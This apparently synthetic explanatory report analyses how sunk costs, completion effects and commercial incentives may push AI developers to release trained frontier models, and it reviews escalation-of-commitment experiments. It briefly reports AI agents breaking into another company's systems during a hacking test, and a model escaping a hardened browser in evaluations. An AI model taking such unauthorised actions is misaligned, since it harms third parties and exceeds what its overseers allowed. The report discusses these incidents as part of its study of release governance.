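# Escalation of commitment and sunk-cost pressure in decisions to release trained AI models

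## What changes between deciding to train a model and deciding to release it?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced, in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Amodei wrote that the company had also paused the general release of new models that were already on their way to launch (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). He did not say how far their training had gone, though the fact that they were nearing launch suggests that they largely existed. Press coverage tended to conflate the two decisions. For example, the headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) is about release, but the article is mostly about training. A company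 that refuses to train a model gives up a plan, but by the time it refuses to release one, it has already paid for the model and people are waiting for it.

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time, can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the developer spends most of that before it knows whether the model is safe to release. The spending and the expectations that come with it may make it harder to decide against release than it would have been at the start. Psychologists and management researchers have studied this pattern in other settings since the 1970s. No published study appears to have measured it inside an AI developer, so the argument that it affects AI release decisions rests on research from other settings, inference, and the companies' public actions.

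An example about an old car introduces the terms. A woman has spent $3,000 on a new engine and booked an inspection before doing any more work. At the inspection, a mechanic finds rust in the frame. Welding the frame would cost $4,000, and the finished car would sell for $3,500. A scrapyard would pay $500 for the car today.

The $3,000 is a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered. Her choice at the inspection is a go/no-go decision, made at a set point, about whether to proceed. On these figures she should stop, because spending $4,000 would raise the car's value by only $3,000, from $500 as scrap to $3,500. If she orders the welding because the engine would otherwise go to waste, she shows the sunk-cost effect, which is a greater willingness to continue because of what has already been spent, when future costs and benefits are the same. Escalation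 of commitment is a broader term for persisting with a course of action after evidence that it is failing, for psychological, social or organisational reasons. For example, she might continue because she bought the car against her brother's advice and wants to avoid his criticism.

A developer can continue with an AI model that fails the company's own safety rules but succeeds commercially. The car loses money for the person who carries on with it, whereas an unsafe model may sell very well, and much of the harm may fall on people outside the company.

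### The stages of development

The stages overlap and vary by developer, but a frontier model usually goes through them in the order below. The column on who decides is the least certain because companies seldom name the people who sign off.

| Stage | What a "no" can stop | Who usually decides | Spending so far | Knowledge of the model's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and budget approval | The whole project | Chief executive and research leaders, with the board for large sums | Small experiments, perhaps long contracts for computing | Forecasts from earlier and smaller models |
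| Pretraining | The start of the run, or the rest of it | Chief executive and research leaders | A growing bill, mostly for computing | Little about how the finished model will behave |
| Post-training | Particular runs or training tasks | Research leaders, and top executives after an incident | All of pretraining and part of post-training | First signs of the model's behaviour |
| Safety testing | Progress to wider use | Safety staff advise, executives decide | Nearly the whole cost of development | Measured capabilities and tested safeguards |
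| Internal deployment | Some or all use by staff | Executives, under the company's safety rules | The same, plus running costs | Behaviour in real work |
| Limited release | Access for certain customers, or to certain capabilities | Executives | The same, plus preparations for launch | Findings of outside users |
| General release | The public launch | Chief executive, sometimes with the board | Development and launch preparations in full | The most that anyone has before public use |

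At the budget stage, formal power lies at the top of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes a board with a majority of directors elected by a trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, and the company has a legal duty to balance stockholders' money against the public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. But a developer commits to some of the spending before it approves a particular model, and may do so before anyone has proposed one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and quoted a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud agreements.

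Pretraining is the first and usually longest training stage, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. It produces a base model, from which the developer can make several released versions. Anthropic's six-week delay postponed a pretraining run that had not yet begun. The company had disclosed the delay a month earlier in its share-offering papers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, and said it needed better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and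 the computers for their post-training. This is speculation, but stopping before a run starts does leave the computers free for other work.

Post-training shapes how the pretrained model behaves. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. A developer can pause one part of post-training without stopping the rest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the clearest public account of this. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skill. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for its upcoming model, Astra, although Astra had played no part in the break-in. It kept larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer. It restarted the main one on 28 August, but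 some smaller experimental runs remained on hold after that.

A developer's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards, is supposed to take effect during safety testing. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explained the core idea in 2025 using Anthropic's policy at the time, which the company has since rewritten. The developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commits to withholding the model if the risk is too high, until adequate safeguards are in place. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction alone.

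OpenAI had warned earlier that Astra might reach the Critical level, but it could only find out by testing the trained model. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, that its new safeguards were sufficient, and that it planned to release the model soon.

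Test results may not constrain the decision to release a model. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wrote that all major developers test before release, but he doubted that the tests have "any teeth". Anthropic also warned investors that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

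Developers often start using a model in their own work, known as internal deployment, well before the public hears of it. OpenAI pointed out that a model may take harmful unauthorised actions during development as well as after release. Amodei wrote, in the passage Johnson quoted, that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while testing continued. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research into more capable ones, though Business Today reported that safety work may begin as soon as the model is approved for internal use. A company that decides against general release can therefore still make considerable use of the model internally.

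Limited release lets a developer decide who gets which capabilities, rather than only whether to release the model. OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but limit its most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, then extend access to more defenders of computer systems. A developer keeps learning about a model after general release, because the public will try things that no tester thought of. By then the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model, but it can no longer decide against launching it.

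### Knowledge comes after the money

The last two columns of the table show the central difficulty. Before pretraining, the developer can decide against the model cheaply, but it has only a forecast to base that decision on. By the time the test results are in, it knows far more but has already spent nearly all of the model's development budget. Good management can't remove this difficulty entirely, because the most important tests can't be run until there is a model.

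A developer can partly avoid sunk-cost pressure by judging its own readiness before it spends money on training, even if it cannot yet judge the model. Anthropic's pretraining delay is an example. Amodei's stated reason was that the next generation of models called for better security and alignment (roughly, making a model act as its developers intend) than the company had at the time.

Other pressures build up alongside the spending. Investors fund a developer because they expect revenue from new models, although Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening after it announced its delays. Teams that have spent a year or more on a model may come to see its release as proof that their work was worthwhile. Once customers and partners have planned around a release schedule, the developer can't postpone without having to explain why.

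### Bias, incentive and justified change

A company might release a model that it would never have trained had it foreseen the test results. The sunk-cost effect may explain this, but a company could also make the same decision without any error of reasoning.

Judgement is biased when people weigh the evidence wrongly because of what they have spent or because they approved the project themselves. They might read an ambiguous result as a pass, or keep ordering tests until one comes out well. Detecting bias requires comparing decisions in which the future prospects are the same and only the past differs. The woman with the car is biased if she orders the welding but would have refused it had an uncle given her the same car, with its new engine, for free.

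Commercial incentives can lead a company to the same release even when it sees the evidence clearly. A new model brings in customers and helps the developer keep up with its rivals. Amodei describes American frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart", so even weeks of delay matter. Counting these gains is not a fallacy, because they lie in the future. But the developer collects the revenue, while others may bear much of the harm. The garage that recommends the welding because it will earn $4,000 from the job has a similar conflict of interest. Such incentives exist before training too, but they are stronger when the revenue is weeks away instead of a year or more.

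The calculation can also change in a way that justifies a different answer. If the welding costs $1,000, the woman should have it done, because it raises the value of the car by $3,000. Nobody who foresaw both bills would have started, since the engine and welding together cost $4,000 and the car is worth $3,500, but the engine is now a sunk cost and should no longer count. Similarly, when a company decides whether to train a model, the benefits must outweigh both the cost of training and the expected harm. At release, they need only outweigh the harm and any remaining costs. An outsider who had no stake in the company and counted the harm to everybody would therefore approve the release of some models that he would not have paid to train. Test results also change the calculation, and bad ones can justify refusing to release a model however small the remaining cost.

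The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Assigning the release decision to someone who had no part in approving the training might correct for bias, but it would do little about an incentive that the whole company shares. Addressing that incentive requires changing how much the company gains from release or loses if the model causes harm. If the case for release has changed for good reason, the release decision needs no correction, and the only remaining question is whether the company should have started training the model.

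Real cases can be harder to classify. A manager who expects blame for a wasted training run has a sensible personal reason to push for release, even when release is bad for the company. By the definition above, that is escalation of commitment, though nobody has reasoned badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, is another example. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relayed a Bloomberg report, safety staff warned Amodei just before the launch that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing launches, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the launch for more tests, a decision he called painful. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

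Going by that account, the release looks justified, and the delay is evidence against the idea that money or momentum alone decided the matter. But the tests came out the way the company must have hoped, so Amodei never had to refuse to release the model.

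## Would a company free of bias also find it harder to refuse release than to refuse training?

A company free of bias would usually find it harder to refuse release too. The cost of training should not affect the release decision once it has been spent, so even a company that reasons perfectly will release some models that it would have refused to train. The number of such models depends on how much of the cost can no longer be recovered at release and on what else the company can do with them.

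### What a model costs

Estimates of a single model's cost can differ twentyfold, depending on what they count. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the final training run, which produces the released model, cost $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Because a developer can reuse its chips, they counted only electricity and the value the chips lost during the run. (They assumed that existing chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones come onto the market.) When they priced training runs at cloud rental rates instead, the costs were about twice as high on average. Buying all of GPT-4's hardware outright would have cost about $800 million.

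A developer also pays for experiments, failed attempts and testing, which bring the total computing for a model to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. With those included, GPT-4's hardware cost was $90 million. Staff pay, including shares in the company, accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs across the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied most closely. The staff figures are rough because they depend on guesses about how much time each contributor spent on a model, and Gemini Ultra had 941 contributors.

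These numbers are now out of date. The cost of the final run had been growing 2.4-fold a year, which would take the most expensive run to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. But final runs are a small part of what developers now spend on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, and only about $500 million of that on the final runs of all the models it released. At two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for 22.6% and 12.3% of this spending. The rest went on work such as experiments, generating data and training models that the companies never released. Three companies are a small sample, and the estimates have wide margins of error.

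Spending on final training runs can fall while spending on research computing rises. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computing than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on research computing was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also reported that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for all purposes for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

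The newest figures come from Anthropic's S-1, its share-offering document of October 2026. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in all of 2025, though that figure may not cover the same kinds of spending.

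Anthropic does not disclose what any single model cost. It runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so even the company might struggle to give one figure. Final runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If they took the same share of the $5.93 billion, they would have cost Anthropic close to $600 million in six months. That is only a guess at the scale, since the share may have changed a great deal.

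Much of this money isn't wasted if the company doesn't release the model. The company can reuse the chips, and its researchers keep what they learned from the experiments. The final training run is the spending most specific to one model, but even that produces a base model that the company can train further. Headline figures for spending on a model therefore tend to overstate what the company would lose by refusing release.

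The same figure can also overstate what the company would save by refusing to train. Under a long-term computing contract, a developer may owe rent whether or not it uses the chips. Cancelling a training run then frees the chips for other work but doesn't reduce the rent. Freeing them can still be valuable. Anthropic told investors that its customers want more computing than it has, so it could use spare chips immediately. When a company decides whether to train, the relevant cost is whatever it can still avoid paying, plus what its chips and people could earn on other work. The $500 million in the examples below is this kind of cost.

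### A model that the company should not have trained

Suppose training a model costs $500 million and releasing it would earn $800 million. Release would also cost the company an expected $400 million in lawsuits, fines and lost customers from any harm the model causes. If the company had known this in advance, it would have refused to train the model, because it would lose $100 million overall (800 − 400 − 500= −100).

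But suppose the company forecast only $100 million of harm and so expected a profit of $200 million. It trains the model, and tests then show that the harm would be $400 million. The company can't recover the $500 million it spent on training. Release would now bring in $800 million and cost $400 million, so an unbiased company with no other use for the model would release it and be $400 million better off than if it had shelved it.

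The company's decisions depend on the revenue from release (*R*), the expected cost of harm to the company (*H*), and the cost of training (*C*). If release is the only way to make money from the model, the company should train when *R* − *H* is greater than *C*, but release whenever *R* − *H* is greater than zero. In the example, it would refuse to train if it expected more than $300 million of harm, but refuse to release only if it expected more than $800 million. The $500 million difference between those limits equals the cost of training and arises without any error of reasoning.

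Three things vary in the table: the model's salvage value (what it is still worth to its developer if this version is not released now), bias in the decision-maker, and harm to people outside the company.

| Case | What release looks worth to the company | What holding the model is worth | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No salvage value | $400 million | Nothing | Release |
| Salvage value of $450 million | $400 million | $450 million | Hold |
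| Same salvage value, with a fifth of the sunk cost credited to release | $500 million | $450 million | Release |
| Same salvage value, no bias, $1 billion of harm to outsiders | $400 million | $450 million | Hold |
| No salvage value, no bias, $1 billion of harm to outsiders | $400 million | Nothing | Release |

If a company has good alternatives to releasing its model, the model's salvage value makes refusing release almost as easy as refusing to train. The company should release only when *R* − *H* is greater than the salvage value, *S*. This lowers the most harm it will accept at release from $800 million to $350 million, which is only $50 million above the limit before training.

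In the biased case, the executives feel that release would keep the training money from going to waste, so they wrongly add $100 million to the value of release. Their mistake costs the company $50 million. The two options differed by only that much, so wrongly adding any amount above $50 million, a tenth of the training cost, would have changed the decision. Without the salvage value, though, the company would have released the model even without the bias. An outsider who knows only that a company released a risky model can't tell whether bias affected the decision.

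The $1 billion of harm falls on people who will never be compensated. If revenue is a fair measure of what customers gain, release is now $600 million worse for society as a whole than putting the model away. The company's own calculations don't change. It still holds the model only when holding is more profitable than release, and it releases when holding is worth nothing. An unbiased company would refuse in that last case only if a court or regulator made it bear more than $400 million of the outsiders' losses.

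Real releases may be more lopsided than this one. Anthropic's revenue from April to June 2026 was $11.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, so $500 million is about four days' revenue. No single model earned the full $11.6 billion. But if a successful release earns several times what the model cost to train, ordinary commercial incentives will determine most release decisions, and sunk-cost bias will matter only in close ones.

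### What a withheld model is still worth

A developer can recover value from a withheld model by training it further, using it internally or selling restricted access to it.

Further post-training can be cheap compared with starting again, because the base model already exists. Denain and Wu thought it likely that the models developers sell privately to particular customers are often public models with a little extra training. A repair also adds training to an existing model. Suppose 12 weeks of post-training would cost $50 million and remove all the expected harm in the example, and each week of delay would lose $25 million in sales. The repaired model would then be worth 800 − 50 − 300, or $450 million, the salvage value in the table. A repair that took more than 14 weeks would be worth less than the $400 million from releasing the flawed model at once.

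So the salvage value depends heavily on how fast rivals advance. Epoch AI measured how long each leading model stayed at the top of its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 tests. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The median for the 17 models that led between GPT-4 and June 2026 was about seven weeks, so a 14-week repair would take about as long as two typical leads.

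The median probably makes the race look a little faster than it is. Epoch counted any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference was within the margin of error. A model also goes on earning after it loses first place, since customers care about price and reliability as well as test scores. Still, the top of the index has moved a long way in a short time. It stood at about 161 in June 2026, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's scores. A model that led in June and stayed on the shelf until November would have come out roughly 13 points behind, a quarter of the whole rise since GPT-4. (Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds tests, which can shift them by a few points.)

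Internal use may be worth more to a frontier developer than to most companies, because the model can help build its successor. In thezvi's reading of the S-1, this is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. But a developer can use a model internally whether or not it releases it, so most of this value does not affect the choice. The value favours withholding the model only if release would reduce that value.

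Serving a new model to customers takes chips that researchers could have used. Release also gives competitors a chance to copy the model by training on its answers. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, a case that Denain and Wu cite. A developer that keeps a model to itself avoids both problems, although it still has to worry about what the model might do inside the company.

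A company that is short of chips has to take some away from its older models to serve a new one. If it delays the release, it loses only the difference between what the new model and the older ones would have earned on those chips, which may be much less than the new model's total sales. The $800 million in the example refers to that difference.

Restricting access lets the developer keep some of the revenue and avoid some of the harm. It can sell to customers it has vetted, or remove the most dangerous capabilities from the public version, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra's hacking skills. If vetted customers paid $500 million and the expected cost of harm fell to $50 million, restricted access would also be worth $450 million. A company in this position does better by restricting access than by choosing between full release and none.

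### The power to refuse

In the first example, the company trained the model because it had misjudged the harm. But a company can train a model that turns out badly without having misjudged anything. Suppose there is a 70% chance that release would gain the company $800 million and a 30% chance that it would lose $300 million. Training costs $500 million and will reveal which outcome release would have, and a withheld model is worth nothing.

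If the company can refuse a bad release, it gains $800 million in 70% of cases and nothing in the rest. The average return is $560 million, which gives training an expected profit of $60 million. If the company will release the model whatever the tests show, it also loses $300 million in 30% of cases, or $90 million on average. The average return falls to $470 million and training has an expected loss of $30 million, so the project is worth funding only if the company can refuse a bad release.

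Training can be worthwhile even if the company is not certain to stop a bad model. If *q* is the chance that it does, the expected profit in millions is 60 − 90(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above one third. The company stops a bad model only if its tests find the problem and its executives act on it. If the tests find 60% of bad models and the executives act on half of those findings, *q* is only 30%, and the company should not have started training.

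The public needs a much higher rate. Suppose a bad release also does $1 billion of harm to outsiders. The expected gain for everybody is then 60 − 390(1 − *q*), which is positive only if the company stops at least 85% of bad models. An investor could sensibly back a developer that stopped half of them, even though the rest of the world would lose.

Developers often justify training a risky model by promising to test it and to withhold it if it proves dangerous. The example shows how much that argument depends on the company keeping its promise. Any reason to doubt that the company will refuse release later is also a reason for it not to train the model now.

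Here the promise is fairly credible, because a bad release would lose the company money. Bias alone would make the executives go ahead only if it added more than $300 million, three fifths of the sunk cost, to the value they put on release. The promise is much less credible if most of the harm falls on outsiders. In the first example with no salvage value, a company that had promised to protect the public would gain $400 million by breaking that promise once the model was ready. An honest executive might make the promise before training and then find it very costly to keep, so it needs stronger backing than good intentions.

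### Can it be rational to honour sunk costs?

This report has so far treated giving any weight to past spending as a mistake. But some economists and philosophers think it can be reasonable to honour sunk costs, that is, to count them as a reason to continue.

*Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) showed how a manager could persist with a bad project purely to protect his reputation. In the model, he chooses between two projects without knowing how talented he is. Talented managers are more likely to see from the start which project suits the circumstances. A manager who can't see it has to guess, and he learns the answer partway through. If he guessed wrong, switching is more profitable, even after the cost of the change. But switching shows future employers that he didn't know the answer at the start, so they offer him lower wages.

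A manager who switches gains *J* immediately but loses *F* in future wages, so the manager switches if *J* is greater than *F* and persists if it is smaller. *F* is larger when most managers who guess wrong admit it, because persisting then looks like better evidence of talent, and smaller when most of them hide it. In the middle range, managers in this position persist some of the time.

The errors disappear when employers can see the same information as the manager, because they then learn nothing new when he switches. They also disappear when his reputation is already settled, or when talent makes little difference to his wages. The paper ends with a sketch of why persistence might increase with the amount spent. The later a manager discovers his mistake, the worse it reflects on him and the more the project has cost. On this account, he persists to protect his reputation, and the money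 itself has no effect.

An executive who approved an expensive training run could be in a similar position when the test results come in. If Kanodia and colleagues are right, the pressure to release should be strongest when few people see those results, and weaker when the board, the staff and outside testers see them too. The pressure might be worse than in their model, because there the manager owns the firm and bears the loss from his own error, whereas at an AI developer shareholders and the public would bear much of it.

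However, the paper's model does not allow for a manager gaining respect by stopping. An executive who withholds a dangerous AI model may look careful as well as short-sighted, and investors did not punish Anthropic when it announced its delays in November 2026. In any case, honouring a sunk cost can be rational here only for the manager, and the paper gives no reason for the company to want him to do it.

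In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), R. Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argue more broadly that past spending can carry information about a project's prospects, affect the spender's reputation, and limit what the spender can afford to do next. For instance, a team that has solved most of a problem may be right to expect the rest to go quickly.

The results of past effort can also be a reason to stop. Suppose a model's safety flaw has a 50% chance of being fixable, and if it is, each round of post-training has a 50% chance of fixing it. The first round then has a 25% chance of success. After three failures, the chance that the flaw is fixable has fallen to 11%, and the next round has less than a 6% chance of working. A team would be wrong to order that fourth round because it has already paid for three.

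The argument about limited means applies more to some AI developers than others. A small company that has spent everything on one model may have nothing else to sell. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi's account of the S-1, so the price of one training run would hardly prevent it from starting another. Time and chips are scarcer than money. A company that has spent a year on one model can't have a different one ready next month.

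These points are sound and consistent with the textbook rule that sunk costs should not count. In each case, past spending matters because it reveals or changes something about the future. A decision-maker who already had that information would have no further reason to consider past spending.

Thomas Kelly (2004) goes further in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past*. He argues that a person can reasonably want earlier sacrifices not to have been in vain, and that what the person does now can affect whether they were. This reason concerns the past itself. A research team that gave up a year of evenings and weekends for a model may want that effort to lead to something, and that wish isn't obviously irrational.

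In the first example, suppose the team's wish that its work not be in vain is worth $100 million to the company's leaders, so that release is worth $500 million to them and holding is worth $450 million. The sums are the same as in the biased case, and the company releases the model. Whether this is an error depends on whether the wish deserves that much weight. It seems to deserve very little against harm to strangers, who did not ask the team to make sacrifices. The work would also not be in vain if it went into a safer version or showed other researchers what to avoid, and a disastrous release would do little to make the team's sacrifices worthwhile.

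Ryan Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, starts from how a person's choices, taken together, look to others. Someone who pays for a project and then drops it seems to have suffered what Doody calls "diachronic misfortune", meaning that his choices over time have left him worse off than others he could have made. Continuing the project can let people tell a better story about him, which he may reasonably want because they prefer to work with someone whose choices make sense. Unlike the manager in the reputation model, he need not be thinking about his next salary.

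People clearly care about looking consistent, and a chief executive whose decisions make headlines has more reason to than most. But this is a weak excuse for exposing others to danger, and a company can often give a better account of its decisions without releasing the model. In the second example, there was a 30% chance from the start that the tests would come out badly. If the company had said so before training, it could withhold the model without seeming to have made a mistake.

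## What have experiments and field data shown about sunk costs and escalation?

When asked to imagine having already invested in a failing project, people often choose to put more money into it. The effect is much less consistent when real money is at stake or when people can learn from repeated decisions. Its cause is also hard to identify, because a failing project has usually used a lot of money, has someone responsible for that spending, and looks nearly finished. All three are true of a newly trained AI model, so it matters which of them makes stopping difficult.

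### Responsibility for the original decision

Much of the research on escalation goes back to *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976). Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would receive $10 million for research and development. Others were told that a different executive had chosen. Staw then gave all the students invented results for the next five years, in which the funded division had either recovered or continued to decline. Finally, the students divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

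Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it an average of about $13 million, while the other three groups averaged between $8 million and $10 million. Bad news increased investment only among people who had made the original choice, a pattern called the personal responsibility effect. Every group faced the same $10 million of past spending, so the size of the sunk cost can't explain the difference. If the effect applies to AI developers, an executive who inherits a trained model should find it easier to shelve than the executive who approved its training.

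However, other researchers have had trouble reproducing Staw's result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave his task to 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more people than he had used. Participants gave somewhat more money to divisions that had done well, regardless of who had chosen those divisions. Staw's theory predicts an interaction between responsibility and bad news, but the researchers found no sign of one (*F* = 0.15, *p* = 0.70).

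Białek and colleagues' version of Staw's experiment may have made people feel less responsible. Staw had students justify their first choice in writing, but Białek and colleagues left that step out because his hypothesis did not mention it. Most of their participants were aged 18 to 26 and completed the task as a survey with no attention checks, though the researchers removed those who finished suspiciously fast or slowly. An executive who has argued to a board for an expensive training run is probably more committed to that choice than someone who chose a division in a survey.

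Earlier replication attempts also gave mixed results. Białek and colleagues cite one that found escalation in simulated managerial decisions, one that did not find it in marketing, and one that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists another mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw. The effect probably exists under some conditions, but it seems much less dependable than Staw's original figures suggest.

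### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, studied the effect of past spending itself. They asked students to imagine running an airline that had invested $10 million in a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a plane that also evaded radar and was much faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish their own plane.

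Other students read that the company had not started work on a radar-proof plane, but that an employee had suggested spending its last $1 million of research funds on one, despite the same superior rival. Only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed.

The gap is large, but the two groups faced different choices. In the first version, $1 million completes a $10 million plane, while in the other it pays for an entire plane, presumably a poor one. Arkes and Blumer anticipated this objection and ran another version in which the new plane would cost $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 agreed to build it. The planes were now comparable, but the students who had not started the project had to spend ten times as much to get one. Neither comparison holds both the future cost and the finished product constant, as the definition of the sunk-cost effect requires.

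Past spending may also change how people judge a project's chances. Arkes and Blumer asked a different group of students how likely the plane was to succeed financially. Those whose version of the scenario included a past investment put the chance at 41% on average, compared with 34% for the others. The difference is modest, and the versions again differed in other ways too. But if investing makes people more optimistic, executives who read an ambiguous safety test as a pass may sincerely believe that it is one.

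Arkes and Blumer's theatre experiment is a cleaner test, because it used real purchases and gave everyone the same tickets. The researchers charged the first 60 people to buy season tickets at the Ohio University Theater either the full $15 or a discounted $13 or $8, in random order. They excluded six people who had bought tickets as couples, then counted how many tickets the other 54 used.

Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. The larger discount made almost no further difference, although it should have reduced attendance more if the amount paid mattered. The results were barely significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and would have missed the usual 5% threshold on a two-tailed test. Over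 the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The experiment is evidence that a sunk cost can influence real behaviour for several months, but one small study with borderline results can't establish how strongly.

Another well-known result from the same paper is weaker evidence for a sunk-cost effect than it seems. Students imagined having paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. When they learned that the trips were on the same weekend, 33 of 61 chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer attributed this to the larger sunk cost. But when they told other students that they had won a free trip and could choose between the two, 44 of 86 still picked the $100 trip, though they had spent nothing on either. Perhaps students took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, whatever they were told about enjoyment.

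The relative size of an investment may matter more than the absolute amount, a finding that Bornstein and Chapman (1995) attribute to Garland and Newport (1991). If it holds for companies, the same training bill should put more pressure on a small developer than on one as rich as Anthropic. Time spent may also have a weaker sunk-cost effect than money spent. Soman (2001) found this difference in experiments that Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) revisited in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*. A year of a team's work might therefore create less pressure than the wages paid for it would suggest, although the team may have other reasons to care about the work.

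### Money or completion?

In the plane story, 90% of the money has been spent and 90% of the work is done, so we can't tell from the answers which of these persuaded students to continue. Howard Garland (1990) used the same kind of story but varied the share of the budget already spent from 10% to 90%. Willingness to continue rose steadily with spending, but the project's progress still rose with spending too.

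Conlon and Garland (1993) separated the effect of money already spent from the effect of how close a project is to completion. They told some participants that the company had spent most of its budget and had little to show for it, and others that it had spent little but had nearly finished. Willingness to continue depended on how much of the project was complete, and once people knew that, the amount already spent made little difference. This greater readiness to continue a project because it is nearly finished, whatever it has cost, is called the completion effect. Moon (2001) later varied both factors in a similar way and found that each had an effect, so completion probably explains only part of what earlier studies had attributed to sunk costs.

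A model that is ready except for its release is about as complete as a project can be. If the pressure to release comes from how complete the project is rather than how much was spent on it, a cheap model creates as much pressure at that point as an expensive one, and falling training costs won't reduce it. The pressure should also grow throughout development, even in months when the company spends almost nothing.

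Some of this is sensible, since a small last step can be worth taking, like the $1,000 weld on the old car. But the work on an AI model can be 99% done while nearly all of its possible harm to the public still lies ahead. People who think of release as a small last step may be judging it by the effort it takes rather than the harm it could do.

In a meta-analysis, Stefan Roth, Thomas Robbert and Lennart Straus (2015) distinguished two kinds of sunk-cost experiment. Some test whether people will put more into an unfinished project, like the radar-proof plane, and others test whether people will use something they have already bought, like a theatre ticket. Releasing a trained model resembles using the ticket, because it needs little further investment, while repairing an unsafe model resembles finishing the plane.

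Escalation could therefore delay a release as well as speed it up, if a team keeps paying for repairs when it would do better to start again. The repairs would waste the company's money, but the public would be safer than if the team had released the flawed version.

### Why people continue

Psychologists have offered several explanations besides completion. One is self-justification, in which people continue because stopping would mean admitting they had made a bad decision. Another is loss framing, in which people who see themselves as already losing take risks to get back to where they started. A third is aversion to waste, in which people dislike leaving something they paid for unused, or dislike appearing wasteful to others.

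The explanations make different predictions. Those in the last column are inferences, because nobody has tested them at an AI developer.

| Explanation | When pressure to continue should be strongest | What should reduce it for a trained AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | The decision-maker chose the project and it has gone badly | Somebody who did not approve the training decides |
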